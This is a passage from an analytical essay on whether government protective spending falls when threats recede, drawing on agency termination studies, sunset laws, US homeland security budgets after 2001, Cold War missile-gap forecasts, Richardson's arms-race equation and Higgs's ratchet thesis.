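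Much of this comes from sampling. Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, so he missed any that were created and closed in between. If a government had created 100 agencies in 1924, closed 60 within ten years and kept the rest, he would have counted the 40 survivors and none of the closures. Lewis reports Kaufman's result as 27 deaths among 421 agencies, or 6 per cent, but that larger total seems to include agencies created after 1923, which were counted only if they lasted until 1973. Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside executive departments, which may be less likely to be closed than independent ones.

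Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, also found that the risk of termination is highest about five years after an agency starts work. Many of Kaufman's organisations had passed that age before he began counting, so his figure is a reasonable guide to an old agency's prospects, but Lewis's is a better guide for a new one. Lewis's result isn't an outlier. Glor (2013) reviewed studies of how often organisations die, discarded the biased and unusual ones, and found a higher death rate in the American federal government than in private companies, which Glor had expected to have the highest.

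### What counts as an ending

Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government had abolished it and all its functions, or if its name, location and functions had all changed. He did not count agencies that had only changed their names or moved whole into a larger body. This definition is sensible for studying political control, but it means that much of the work, and presumably much of the money, continued after many of the terminations he counted.

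Lewis accepts that the federal government rarely gives up an activity once a law has authorised it. For example, when the Secretary of Agriculture abolished the Agricultural Stabilization and Conservation Service in October 1994, the Consolidated Farm Service Agency took over its functions, according to the *United States Government Manual*, the handbook from which Lewis compiled his list. When Congress ended the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a Surface Transportation Board to do the commission's remaining work. *Bureaucratic Deaths*, in The Wilson Quarterly, notes that the Council on Economic Policy lasted a year before another board absorbed it. Congress closed the Bureau of Mines more thoroughly, eliminating its staff and most of its functions.

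*Organizational Demography* describes a looser definition, under which even a change of name ends the previous form of an organisation, as when the Dutch government renamed its air traffic control body in 1998. Under that definition, renaming an AI institute would end it, whereas Lewis would also require changes in its functions and location. Neither definition covers whether the spending stopped, which matters most for a protective budget. Kaufman and Lewis both counted organisations, but an organisation can end while its budget continues under another name, or survive on a tenth of its former funding.

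Lewis also found that the causes of agencies ending had little to do with whether they had finished their work. An agency was about 67 per cent more likely to end in a given year if the president was from a different party from the one in office when it was created. The risk roughly doubled when one party controlled both Congress and the White House, and more than doubled in wartime, when presidents reorganise the government for the war effort. Agencies that Congress created were about half as likely to end as those created by executive order.

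He did not measure whether the problems that the agencies dealt with had grown or shrunk, so closures may still have tracked those problems. But the pattern suggests that agencies are closed mainly when their political opponents come to power. Budget pressure doesn't seem to have the same effect. Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were less likely to end when deficits were high, perhaps because closing one costs money before it saves any. If opponents are the main cause, a high closure rate should give little reassurance to a sponsor worried about obsolete agencies, since politicians may be closing useful ones and leaving the obsolete ones alone.

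### Sunset laws

A sunset law sets a date on which a body ends unless the legislature votes to renew it, which is meant to make closure depend on a review. Colorado passed the first such law in 1976, and 36 states had one by 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Sunset Commission* (2011). The United States Senate passed a federal version 87 to 1 in 1978, but it never became law.

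Most of the closures under these laws came early. Daniels, in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, cites surveys that counted 271 state boards and agencies ended by 1982 and 325 by January 1989, so about five sixths of the closures came in the first six years. This is what one would expect if the early reviews removed the easiest targets and the remaining agencies learned how to pass. The closures did not necessarily make the government smaller. Florida ended 90 agencies under its law and created 104 new ones.

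These totals omit the number of reviews, so they can't show how often a review led to closure. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* gives both figures. It lists 603 reviews since 1977. The legislature abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, and abolished another 54 but merged them or transferred their work. So about 7 per cent of reviews ended in outright closure and 9 per cent in a merger or transfer. An agency's lifetime chance of closure is higher, since it faces a review about every 12 years.

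Definitions are a problem here too. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2009 guide from the Texas commission that claimed 58 abolished agencies and 12 consolidated ones. The total number of outright closures can hardly have fallen since then, so the 58 probably included agencies whose work had gone elsewhere. In 2025 the legislature let the Texas Lottery Commission expire by declining to pass a renewal bill, but it moved the lottery to the state's licensing department, which still runs it.

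The commission, which has an interest in showing large savings, estimates that its work has returned $17 for every $1 the state has spent on it since 1985, and about $1.1 billion in total. Most of the recent savings did not come from closing agencies. The 2025 changes should save a net $135 million over five years, and the largest item, worth $147 million before costs elsewhere are subtracted, comes from placing prisoners in rehabilitation programmes more quickly. This is a real benefit if the estimate holds, but a state could buy this kind of ordinary management advice without threatening to abolish agencies.

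Other states got less for their money. South Carolina dropped its process in 1998 after finding that the reviews cost far more than the eliminated programmes had saved, according to the Center for Effective Government. By 1990, 12 of the 36 states had already given up their reviews, citing the expense, the time, heavy lobbying and the small number of closures. Illinois was among them, although its reviews had ended 50 bodies. Part-time legislators with few staff found the reviews especially hard. Even the Texas commission was nearly abolished in 1993.

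The most favourable evidence comes from Jones and Quandt, who used about 60 years of data on American states. Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute, *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, associates sunset laws with a 27 per cent rise in output per person within ten years. That is implausibly large for a periodic review of state boards. The estimate shrinks considerably when the researchers exclude states without a good match for comparison, and some groups of states show losses. The finding that gains taper after about five years is easier to believe, because it fits the record of closures.

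Part of the trouble with a sunset law is that an agency the legislature does not renew gets nothing, instead of keeping last year's budget. This strengthens an agency that can make an all-or-nothing offer. For example, a legislature that would otherwise have no flood warnings will renew a flood-warning service along with any waste in it. Texas reduces this problem by letting its sunset commission propose changes as well as closure, and about 80 per cent of the commission's recommendations to the legislature since 2001 have become law.

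The review also has to come at the right time. The Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) gives 12 years as the typical period for which an agency is renewed. New polio cases fell by 86 per cent in about three years, but a polio agency that Texas had renewed for 12 years in 1954 could have continued until 1966 without a required review of whether the state still needed it.

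## American homeland security after 2001

Donors to the March of Dimes could compare its budget with the number of new polio patients each year. Deaths from terrorism in the United States are a much poorer yardstick for homeland security budgets, because nearly all of them came on one day. Terrorist attacks killed 3,029 people in the country in 2001, according to de Rugy's *What Does Homeland Security Spending Buy?* (2004). Mueller and Stewart's *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014) counts 19 people killed by Islamist terrorists over the next twelve years. Thirteen of them died in a shooting at the Fort Hood army base in Texas in 2009, and three in the bombing of the Boston Marathon in 2013. Some later attacks were deadlier, including a 2016 shooting that killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, but none killed nearly as many as the attacks of September 11.

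### Spending that rose and stayed up

Federal spending on homeland security across all departments was $16.9 billion in fiscal year 2001 by de Rugy's count, and the government budgeted $49.9 billion for 2006. Mueller and Stewart give a higher figure for 2001, $20.1 billion, and put 2009 spending at $75 billion. Spending then levelled off. The Office of Management and Budget's *Homeland Security Funding Analysis* gives $71.8 billion for 2015, $71.7 billion for 2016 and a request of $70.5 billion for 2017.

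Even the small fall after 2009 partly reflects what was counted as homeland security. The Defense Department narrowed its definition, which cut its 2014 figure by about $4 billion. The 2015 total also included more than $5 billion for the Commerce Department, which was building a communications network for the emergency services. Without Commerce, spending rose from $66.4 billion in 2015 to a requested $69.9 billion in 2017. The budget rose steeply for about eight years and then stayed near its peak, shrinking mainly through inflation.

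Estimates of the threat fell much sooner. In 2002 intelligence officials thought there might be 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives in the United States. In 2005 the FBI and other agencies reported that they had not found a single true al-Qaeda sleeper cell there. Yet spending in 2009 was about 50% higher than the 2006 budget. If the budget had tracked the threat, its growth should at least have slowed. The FBI's director said in 2005 that he remained "very concerned about what we are not seeing". By that reasoning, failing to find cells could not lower the estimate of the threat.

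More recent figures cover only the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in 2002. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) puts the department's request for 2027 at $118.39 billion. The department does much besides counterterrorism, so this figure doesn't establish a second surge in counterterrorism spending. In the 2006 budget, $14 billion of its $41 billion went to work outside the government's definition of homeland security, such as rescues at sea. Its request for 2026 included $26.47 billion for disaster relief, according to the Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations*.

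The government-wide total also covers more than terrorism. The Office of Management and Budget's figures for 2017 imply about $30 billion for border and transport security, which includes stopping drug smuggling and illegal migration, and less than $6 billion for finding and prosecuting terrorists inside the country. The government would have paid for some of the border work anyway.

### Where 1,667 attacks a year comes from

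Mueller and Stewart applied the break-even test to the increase in spending after 2001. They counted an extra $75 billion a year in 2010 dollars: $50 billion in federal spending, $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion for state and local governments. They left out $10 billion that companies spent, $10 billion for the time passengers lost to airport screening, and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Each omission makes the spending look better than it was.

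Mueller and Stewart then assume that the measures in place before the attacks, together with a more alert public, removed 50 per cent of the risk, and that the new money removed a further 45 per cent. This split is a judgement, but they give reasons to think it favours the new spending. Passengers and crew overpowered both the shoe bomber of 2001 and the underwear bomber of 2009. Governments also tend to adopt the most cost-effective measures first. In a study of shopping centres that they cite, reporting suspicious packages reduced the risk by 60 per cent, while searching bags at the entrances cost far more and reduced it by 15 per cent.

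For the loss in each attack they take $100 million, which they consider high for something like the car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010. The result is

75 billion ÷ (0.45 × 100 million) = 1,667 attacks a year

This is the number of attacks that would succeed each year if there were no protection at all. The older measures and the alert public would stop half of them, about 833. The new spending would stop another 750, and 83 would succeed. Those 750 attacks would have cost $75 billion, exactly what the new spending costs. To break even, the new spending therefore has to stop about two attacks a day, so Mueller and Stewart's "more than four per day" overstates the requirement. The spending still isn't justified, since hardly anyone believes that terrorists would otherwise have bombed America twice a day.

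The answer depends heavily on the size of the attack:

| Loss per attack | Comparable event | Attacks needed with no protection at all | Attacks the new spending must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Shooting at Fort Hood, 2009 | 1,667 a year | 750 a year |
| $500 million | Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | 333 a year | 150 a year |
| $5 billion | London bombings, 2005 | 33 a year | 15 a year |
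| $200 billion | September 11, 2001 | 5 in six years | 3 in eight years |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal, New York | 1 in 30 years | 1 in 67 years |

In their 2014 article, Mueller and Stewart moved the Times Square bomb from the first row to the second. The Boston bombing had killed only three people, but the hunt for the bombers closed businesses and kept visitors away for days in a city that produces close to $1 billion of output a day. They also raised the share of the risk reduction credited to the new spending to 50 per cent. Together these changes cut the break-even number of attacks from 1,667 a year to 300. The figure should not be quoted as a measurement, since revising two guesses lowered it by four fifths. But 300 Boston bombings a year is still an absurd number, and it is absurd to conclude that the spending paid for itself by stopping small attacks.

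The $75 billion may also overstate counterterrorism spending, because the total includes so much border work. If a third of the increase bought other things worth what they cost, the remaining $50 billion would break even at 1,111 attacks a year, each causing $100 million in damage.

In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), Mueller and Stewart express the same result as about 11,500 lives saved a year. The figure is $75 billion divided by $6.5 million, roughly the usual value of a life in such calculations.

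Security measures differ widely in value for money, which an average over the whole budget hides. The FBI spends about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism. If this removes 90 per cent of the risk, it is worth the money if an attack like September 11 would otherwise happen once every 60 years, and Mueller and Stewart accept that some people will find that rate plausible. They also think that stronger cockpit doors are worth the money. De Rugy reports that the doors would cost airlines between $300 million and $500 million over ten years, whereas screening checked bags had already cost taxpayers $10 billion in three years and did little to prevent hijackings. Air marshals and full-body scanners together cost almost as much as the FBI's counterterrorism work, but Mueller and Stewart think they barely reduce the risk. Cutting all these measures by the same percentage would therefore have been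 a poor response to their findings.

### Attacks that nobody sees

Mueller and Stewart address the objection that security measures deterred attacks that would otherwise have happened. They reply that a determined terrorist can nearly always find another target. For example, plotters in the United States have usually chosen military recruiting offices in cities over well-guarded bases. They also point out that there were few plots in the months after September 2001, before most of the new measures were working. These points are good evidence against spending on guards and barriers, which move an attack from one place to another, but weaker evidence against spending on intelligence and policing, which can catch attackers whatever target they choose.

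The authorities may also have stopped serious plots that they kept secret, though Mueller and Stewart doubt it because police agencies usually publicise their successes. Dana Priest, a Washington Post journalist, repeatedly heard officials claim to have foiled undisclosed plots, but when she asked for examples in even the most general terms, they gave none. By one FBI estimate, only a quarter of terrorism cases lead to terrorism charges, so Mueller and Stewart's 54 cases omit some people the police suspected. But none of those who served short sentences on lesser charges appears in a later case.

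A more serious objection is that rare catastrophes dominate the expected loss. A 1 per cent yearly chance of a $5 trillion nuclear attack is an expected loss of $50 billion a year, the same as from 500 attacks a year that each do $100 million of damage. Years with only small attacks, or none, are very weak evidence about the chance of a nuclear one. Anyone who thinks that chance is above 3.3 per cent a year can use Mueller and Stewart's formula to justify the whole increase.

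This defence is weakest in assuming that the new spending removes 45 per cent of the nuclear risk. Much of the money goes to guarding buildings, screening passengers or equipping fire departments, none of which would do much to stop a nuclear bomb. If the spending removed only 5 per cent of the risk, it would break even only if three such attacks would otherwise occur every ten years. Mueller and Stewart advise spending directly on preventing nuclear terrorism, but the same arithmetic could support a stronger conclusion than theirs, that the government spends too little on securing nuclear material.

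Perhaps the public values security for more than the deaths and damage it avoids. A study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested valuing a life lost to terrorism at twice as much as other lives. But doubling the whole loss from an attack would only halve the number of attacks the spending must prevent to be justified, to 150 Boston bombings a year on the 2014 assumptions. Mueller and Stewart add that regulators should not spend in proportion to fear when the same money could save more lives elsewhere. That is a moral position, and a voter who would pay to worry less might reasonably reject it. But Americans' fear of terrorism hardly fell in the twenty years after 2001, so there is little sign that the spending reduced their worry.

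### Something for every state

De Rugy's evidence on where the money went helps to show who was pushing for it. After 2001 Congress guaranteed each state 0.75 per cent of the main fund for terrorism preparedness, with smaller shares for territories such as Guam. These guarantees took about 40 per cent of the fund, and the department divided the rest by population, so neither part depended on risk. As the fund grew from $97 million in 2001 to $2,066 million in 2003, each state's guaranteed minimum rose from less than $1 million to $15.5 million.

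In 2004 Wyoming received $37.74 in grant money per resident, New York $5.41 and California $4.97. Yet a company that supplies risk data to insurers had ranked New York, Washington, Chicago and San Francisco as the cities in the greatest danger. Of the ten places with the most grant money per resident, only Washington was also among the ten most at risk. De Rugy wants the money distributed according to risk, not state size, and spending evenly on all possible targets is expensive. In her example, guarding 100 targets at $20,000 each costs $2 million, but the one expected attack would do only $500,000 of damage.

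The department's Inspector General found similar problems with grants for port security. According to de Rugy, the auditors reported that officials tried to spend all the available money and to reach as many applicants as possible. One port that received $180,000 had fewer than 20 ships a year. Another received more than $130,000 for closed-circuit television, although reviewers had ranked the project 27th out of 29 and thought it would duplicate what the port already had. In two rounds the department gave $32.4 million to 155 private projects that its reviewers had rated below average or worse. In one of those rounds it turned down 54 projects that the reviewers had ranked near the top.

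The best-known evidence is a set of odd purchases. Officials in Lake County, Tennessee, put $30,000 towards a defibrillator that a high school wanted nearby during a basketball tournament. North Pole, a town of 1,570 people in Alaska, received $557,400 for rescue and communications equipment, about $355 per resident. But de Rugy's ten main examples add up to only $3.6 million, out of billions of dollars. The audits found no systematic fraud, and many of the purchases were within the rules. The formula and the port audit are therefore better evidence of waste than these purchases.

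The grants also changed what counted as security. Senator Kent Conrad said local departments had told him that spending plans which had failed before "sailed through" once somebody labelled them homeland security. Washington, D.C. used some of its first grant money for a computerised car-towing system, and $100,000 for the mayor's summer jobs programme. This resembles mission drift, except that the money went to old tasks that had lacked funding.

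Local recipients had an interest in the grants, and so did legislators who could announce them at home. Paying every state also gives a programme defenders across the country when someone proposes to cut it. It is harder to argue that the recipients caused the original surge in funding, because they could not spend the money as fast as it arrived. Of the $6.3 billion provided for state preparedness grants between 2002 and 2004, $5.2 billion was still unspent. Port operators had used only 21 per cent of their awards from the first three rounds and a related city programme.

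Even if the government was overspending on homeland security as a whole, De Rugy thought it was probably spending too little on ports. The Coast Guard estimated that securing them would cost $963 million in the first year and $535 million a year afterwards, but Congress provided $150 million in grants for 2005. The next year's budget included $4.7 billion for aviation security.

### Adding where one should multiply

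Better risk analysis might have corrected these choices. At Congress's request, a committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, spent almost two years examining the department's methods. According to Mueller and Stewart, the committee concluded in 2010 that the department's analysis of natural disasters was nearly state of the art. For terrorism, it found no methods adequate to support decisions, and it advised "only low confidence" in most of the department's risk analyses.

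One elementary error was adding scores that should have been multiplied. The Congressional Research Service had found in 2007 that the department often gave a possible target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, then added up to 20 points for the likelihood of one. Under this method, a remote dam that scored 80 and 0 would rank above a busy station that scored 50 and 20, by 80 points to 70, although nobody expected an attack on the dam. Multiplying the two scores would have given the dam 0 and the station 1,000. Even a correct ranking would not have shown whether either place needed protection, because the highest-ranked risk could still be tiny.

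The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, asked the Department of Homeland Security to study the costs and benefits of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States. The department agreed that the study would be useful but said it would "place significant burdens on agency resources". Mueller and Stewart estimate that it would have taken a few analysts about a year at most. The auditors also called for a cost-benefit study of full-body scanners, which they considered important. Mueller and Stewart found no sign that the department had done one before it began installing the scanners, at a cost of $1.2 billion a year.

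An agency that expected its programmes to fail a test would have good reason not to run it. But the contrast with natural disasters also has a more innocent explanation, since floods and hurricanes leave long records that help estimate how often they will happen. Mueller and Stewart reply that insurers price terrorism anyway. In 2009 the median premium for a property worth $303 million was $9,541 a year, which implies a yearly chance of destruction of less than one in 30,000. The comparison is a little unfair, because the federal government had promised to share insurers' losses from a major attack, so the premiums left out some of the catastrophes that matter most. Still, the difficulty of estimating the likelihood of terrorism doesn't justify adding the scores.

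### The official who gets the blame

Fear of blame can keep a budget high after the threat has fallen, which Niskanen's model could not explain. This can happen even if officials do not want a larger budget.

Suppose an official could abolish an airport measure that each year costs $100 million and prevents an expected $10 million in losses. The public would gain $90 million a year, but the official would keep none of it, and his agency might lose the $100 million. If an attack followed, people would blame him, perhaps even if the measure could not have stopped it. He loses nothing by keeping the measure, so he keeps it. He has the same reason to accept similar measures that others propose, so the measures accumulate.

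The same fear affects threat estimates. Michael Sheehan, a former head of counterterrorism for the New York police, observed that predicting the worst is always safer, because people rarely hold anyone to account for predicting a disaster that did not happen. According to Mueller and Stewart, the homeland security secretary joined others in 2010 in announcing that a large organised attack had become less likely, but that the danger of small, disorganised ones made the overall threat higher than at any time since 2001. Benjamin Friedman, a defence analyst, sees a similar problem in think tanks, where it is easiest to write about how to control a danger without asking how large it is.

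This explanation falls between self-serving growth and public demand. The official is protecting himself, but only because voters would punish him, so a more honest replacement might act the same way.

Mueller and Stewart think that politicians exaggerate this danger to their careers. President Reagan withdrew American troops from Lebanon after a bombing killed 241 of them in 1983, and easily won re-election the next year. In 2007 Michael Bloomberg, the mayor of New York, told people worried about terrorism to "get a life", and went on to win another term. But most of their examples concern how leaders responded after an attack, usually one abroad. None involves a politician who abolished a protective measure at home and then faced an attack it might have prevented, which is what the official in the example fears. Bloomberg comes closest, and he was lucky that no successful attack on his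 city followed.

### Shoes back on

Governments do sometimes relax security. In 2011 the Transportation Security Administration, which runs American airport screening, introduced PreCheck, which lets travellers who have passed a background check keep their shoes on and their laptops packed. In July 2025 the government stopped requiring other passengers to take their shoes off, almost twenty years after making this a general rule.

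This probably happened at airports because millions of passengers experience screening for themselves and can complain about it, while most security spending is invisible to the people who pay for it. Mueller and Stewart put the cost of screening delays at $10 billion a year, about as much as the government was spending on airline security. They also cite an estimate that the added trouble of flying causes at least 500 extra road deaths a year, because some people drive instead. Faster screening can therefore do a lot of good without reducing the agency's budget. PreCheck also gave officials some protection from blame, since they could describe it as a way to concentrate on riskier passengers.

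Britain, Canada and Australia also increased their spending sharply after 2001, but Mueller and Stewart estimate that each spends proportionately much less than half as much on homeland security as the United States. They think Britain faces a considerably greater threat from terrorists at home, and they see no sign that politicians in any of the three countries have suffered for spending less. The comparison is rough, because governments define homeland security differently and because Britain, after decades of fighting the Irish Republican Army, may have needed fewer new measures. American officials fear the political consequences of an attack, but the British ministers responsible for security survived politically after bombers killed 52 people in London in July 2005.

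## American military spending during and after the Cold War

In 2005 nobody could check whether the FBI director was right to worry about terrorists he was "not seeing". American officials had once had similar worries about Soviet missiles, but historians can check those forecasts against the facts because the government has declassified both.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, a weapon that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within weeks it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American politicians began to warn of a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would have far more of these missiles than the United States. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that they were comparing the number of missiles the United States planned to build with estimates of how many the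 Soviet Union would have. In 1959 the secretary of defense told Congress that the Soviet Union could soon be ahead by three to one.

The American intelligence agencies issued a joint forecast in February 1960, and the Air Force dissented from part of it. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history, compares the joint forecast and the Air Force's with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

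| Soviet launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Joint forecast | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

The Air Force's estimate for 1961 was no less accurate than the other agencies' estimates, and the lowest figure in the joint range was 35 times too high. The forecasts diverged only for later years. The United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* contains both forecasts and shows why they differed. Most agencies thought the Soviet Union wanted enough missiles to deter an attack, or to strike first if it expected one. The Air Force's head of intelligence thought it wanted "decisive military superiority" and predicted 880 launchers by mid-1964. His forecast depended on a judgement about Soviet intentions, which nobody could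 test by counting missiles.

The Air Force had the most to gain from a high estimate of Soviet missile numbers. It operated the bombers and land-based missiles, and a large Soviet force would have threatened its bases and strengthened its case for more missiles. It also had support from Democratic senators, including John Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, who were attacking President Eisenhower's defence policy. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money. In August 1960 the Air Force predicted 700 Soviet missiles by mid-1963, the director of the CIA predicted 400, and the Army and Navy predicted 200. The Army and Navy's figure implied that the Soviet Union could destroy American cities in 1961 but not the Air Force's bases. Parkinson and Potter conclude that the 36 dissenting footnotes to the 1960 estimate served the short-term interests of the services that wrote them.

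But self-interest explains only part of the mistake. The Army and Navy gained nothing from exaggerating, yet they had predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 140 launchers in mid-1961, when it had four. All the agencies assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy many SS-6 missiles, the type it kept testing, but it built very few because the SS-6 needed enormous support facilities and could not hold its fuel for long. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had also boasted of mass production, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in 1959. Two years later Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, told them it was a hoax. The CIA's talking paper *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the agency's estimates contributed to the scare but that the Soviet advances of 1957 caused it. The CIA was defending itself, but the Army's and Navy's errors support its account.

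The agencies differed more in how they treated the lack of evidence. Early in 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the Soviet test range. The Air Force, which had kept its own list of suspected sites and handed it over only after a committee demanded it, concluded that the other agencies were missing something. Parkinson and Potter describe a better approach by Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, who worked out that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers. Spy planes had not covered the whole country, but it was hard to believe that they and every other source had missed construction on that scale. Even so, the CIA went on predicting hundreds of missiles.

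The first usable satellite photographs arrived in August 1960. By the following summer, satellite photographs had revealed two missile complexes, and in September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Three months earlier, the Air Force had put the number at 120 or more.

The Minuteman missile and Polaris submarine programmes, which the missile gap had helped to justify, continued after the estimate behind it collapsed. Both had begun under Eisenhower, and Kennedy had sped them up early in 1961. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines carrying another 656 missiles, though the Air Force had wanted a much larger force. But total military purchases, according to Higgs (1988), rose by 11 per cent in real terms between 1960 and 1962, then fell by 1965 to below their 1957 level.

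By 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. A defender of the American programmes could say that the forecasts of a Soviet lead were right but ten years early. But the Soviet Union may have built some of those missiles in response to the American ones.

Eisenhower had resisted demands for a large military build-up after Sputnik, partly because he feared Americans would not want to pay for it. In his farewell address in January 1961, he warned against the "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought" of the "military-industrial complex". Critics have adapted his phrase to other fields, as in "doomer industrial complex". Eisenhower said in the same speech that the country needed a permanent arms industry, and he did not think arms makers had invented the Soviet threat. He worried that such an industry would gain political power whether or not anyone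 planned it.

### Richardson's equation

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker, described arms races with an equation:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here x is a country's military spending, y is its rival's, and dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The coefficient k measures how strongly the country reacts to its rival's spending, and a measures how strongly the cost of its own weapons restrains it. The constant g covers every reason the country would spend even if this rival had no weapons. The rival's spending follows the same equation with x and y exchanged.

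Suppose that k = 0.6, a = 1 and g = 20 for both countries, with spending in billions of dollars a year. Spending stops changing when 0.6y − x + 20 = 0. The countries are identical, so x = y, which gives 0.4x = 20, and each country spends $50 billion a year. Of this, $30 billion is a reaction to the rival and $20 billion comes from g. If the rival disarms and stays disarmed, y = 0 and the country's spending falls towards $20 billion. It reaches about $31 billion after one year and $24 billion after two.

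The remaining 20 may come from lobbying by arms makers or from legislators protecting jobs, but g also includes other enemies and foreign ambitions, so it would be a mistake to call the 20 self-serving. The equation gives the same result for a country that needs 20 to deal with pirates and one that spends 20 to keep its shipyards busy. According to the Cato Institute chapter on threat inflation, American leaders exaggerate dangers mainly because the country is powerful enough to pursue expansive aims abroad, which require public support. On that account, leaders exaggerate to win support for a policy, and a large budget is a means of carrying it out.

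Lobbying can also raise spending by more than it adds to g. If arms makers in one country push its g from 20 to 30, the two countries react to each other until spending settles at about 66 for the first country and 59 for its rival. The lobbyists added 10 to g, but their country's spending rose by almost 16. An official could honestly cite the rival's extra 9 as proof that the threat had grown.

Richardson's equation has no ratchet, because a country responds to a fall in its rival's spending as readily as to a rise. A ratchet requires another assumption, such as that the country reverses only half of its earlier reaction when the rival disarms. Its spending would then settle at 35 instead of 20.

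### Do budgets follow the threat?

In the 1980s defence officials routinely justified increases by pointing to Soviet spending, but a growing number of statistical studies cast doubt on whether the United States reacted to it at all. In *U.S. Defense Spending and the Soviet Estimate*, Ostrom and Marra (1986) used a new estimate of Soviet spending and found that the United States did react, and that this reaction produced a very substantial part of the increases after 1978. Their model treated the budget as a series of decisions and included public opinion. In an earlier dissertation, Marra had tested a similar model on the budgets of 1947 to 1980, with separate steps for the services' request, the president's recommendation, Congress's appropriation and the money spent.

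This shows that budgets followed estimates of the threat, which may have been wrong. Jacobsen (1986) argued in *Les dépenses militaires soviétiques ou le fardeau de la défense soviétique* that official Western estimates of Soviet military spending reflected Western politics more than actual Soviet spending. In 1983 the CIA announced that Soviet spending had grown by only about 2 per cent a year since 1976, more slowly than it had previously thought. A researcher who used the 1960 forecasts of a missile gap would conclude that Kennedy's build-up followed the threat closely, but one who used the actual number of Soviet launchers would find that there had been almost no such threat.

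Hartley and Russett (1992), in *Public Opinion and the Common Defense*, found that public opinion also consistently affected American military spending, less than Soviet military spending did but more than the budget deficit did. They compared changes in spending with changes in survey answers, while allowing for other influences. They also tested whether the government was manipulating opinion to get the budget it wanted, and found no evidence of this. That counts against the simplest version of the claim that military budgets sustain themselves, in which officials deliberately mislead the public to get funding. But their test would detect deliberate campaigns better than sincere errors, and officials who sincerely overestimated Soviet missiles could have alarmed the public without manipulating anyone.

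In *What goes up, must come down?*, Cappella Zielinski, Fordham and Schilde (2017) ran the most direct test of whether military spending falls as readily as it rises, using data from many countries since the Second World War. They had reason to expect that it would not, because armed forces will ask for more money when a threat grows but have an interest in playing down the savings when it shrinks. They found no short-run link between threats and changes in spending, and little evidence of a long-run one. Countries that faced greater threats spent more than other countries, but spending within a country did not rise and fall with its threats over time.

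This finding counts against threat-tracking, but it does not confirm the ratchet, which requires spending to rise with the threat. The study may also understate the link, because a general measure of threat will miss much of what worries a particular government. The United States had one main rival for forty years, so a link would be easier to detect there. Cappella Zielinski and colleagues also found that recessions cut military budgets by more than economic growth raised them, and that budgets then took a long time to recover. This asymmetry is the opposite of a ratchet. A country that sets its defence budget this way could have too little protection for years after a recession, even if the threat had not changed.

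### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs set out the best-known version of the ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). In a war or depression, the government spends more and takes on new powers. It gives up many of these when the crisis ends but keeps some, because the new agencies have defenders and people have grown used to a larger government. The government is therefore larger at the start of the next crisis than it was at the start of the last one.

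Before the Second World War, the United States usually spent no more than about 1 per cent of its national output on the military in peacetime. The share passed 41 per cent during the war and fell only to 4.3 per cent in 1947, its lowest point afterwards. The yearly figures in Higgs's 1988 paper can be used to test each later build-up for self-sustaining growth. Spending is in billions of dollars at 1982 prices.

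| Build-up | Before | Peak | Low point afterwards | Share of the rise reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean War | 60 (1950) | 189 (1953) | 143 (1955) | 35% |
| Kennedy | 147 (1960) | 163 (1962) | 151 (1965) | 74% |
| Vietnam War | 151 (1965) | 210 (1968) | 148 (1976) | 105% |

Only the Korean War led to a large, lasting increase in military spending. Real spending was between $48 billion and $60 billion a year in 1948–50, and after 1952 it never fell below $143 billion. The Vietnam War led to no lasting increase, since by 1976 spending was slightly lower than before the build-up.

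Officials had wanted the Korean War spending increase before the war began. In April 1950 a government paper, NSC 68, called for a large military build-up, which Congress seemed very unlikely to approve. North Korea invaded the South two months later, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson afterwards remarked that "Korea saved us". The political scientist Samuel Huntington guessed that without the war, spending would have risen by about 20 per cent instead of 200. This looks like recipients taking advantage of a shock, but the officials also had good reason to think the old budget was too small, because the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. Higgs himself attributes the higher level of spending mainly to Cold War ideology and the resulting military commitments.

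Other departments would have been well-informed opponents of a larger defence budget, but they also put up little resistance to the build-ups because they had little to lose. Higgs found that civilian government's share of national output was more likely to rise than to fall while military spending grew, and that private consumption and investment bore the whole cost.

Even the lasting increase in military spending after the Korean War disappears when spending is measured as a share of output. Military purchases fell from 13.2 per cent of output in 1953 to 4.8 per cent in 1978, slightly below the 5.0 per cent of 1950. The share of output is a good measure of the burden of military spending, but inflation-adjusted dollars are better for judging whether a budget follows a threat, because economic growth does not by itself increase the threat a country faces.

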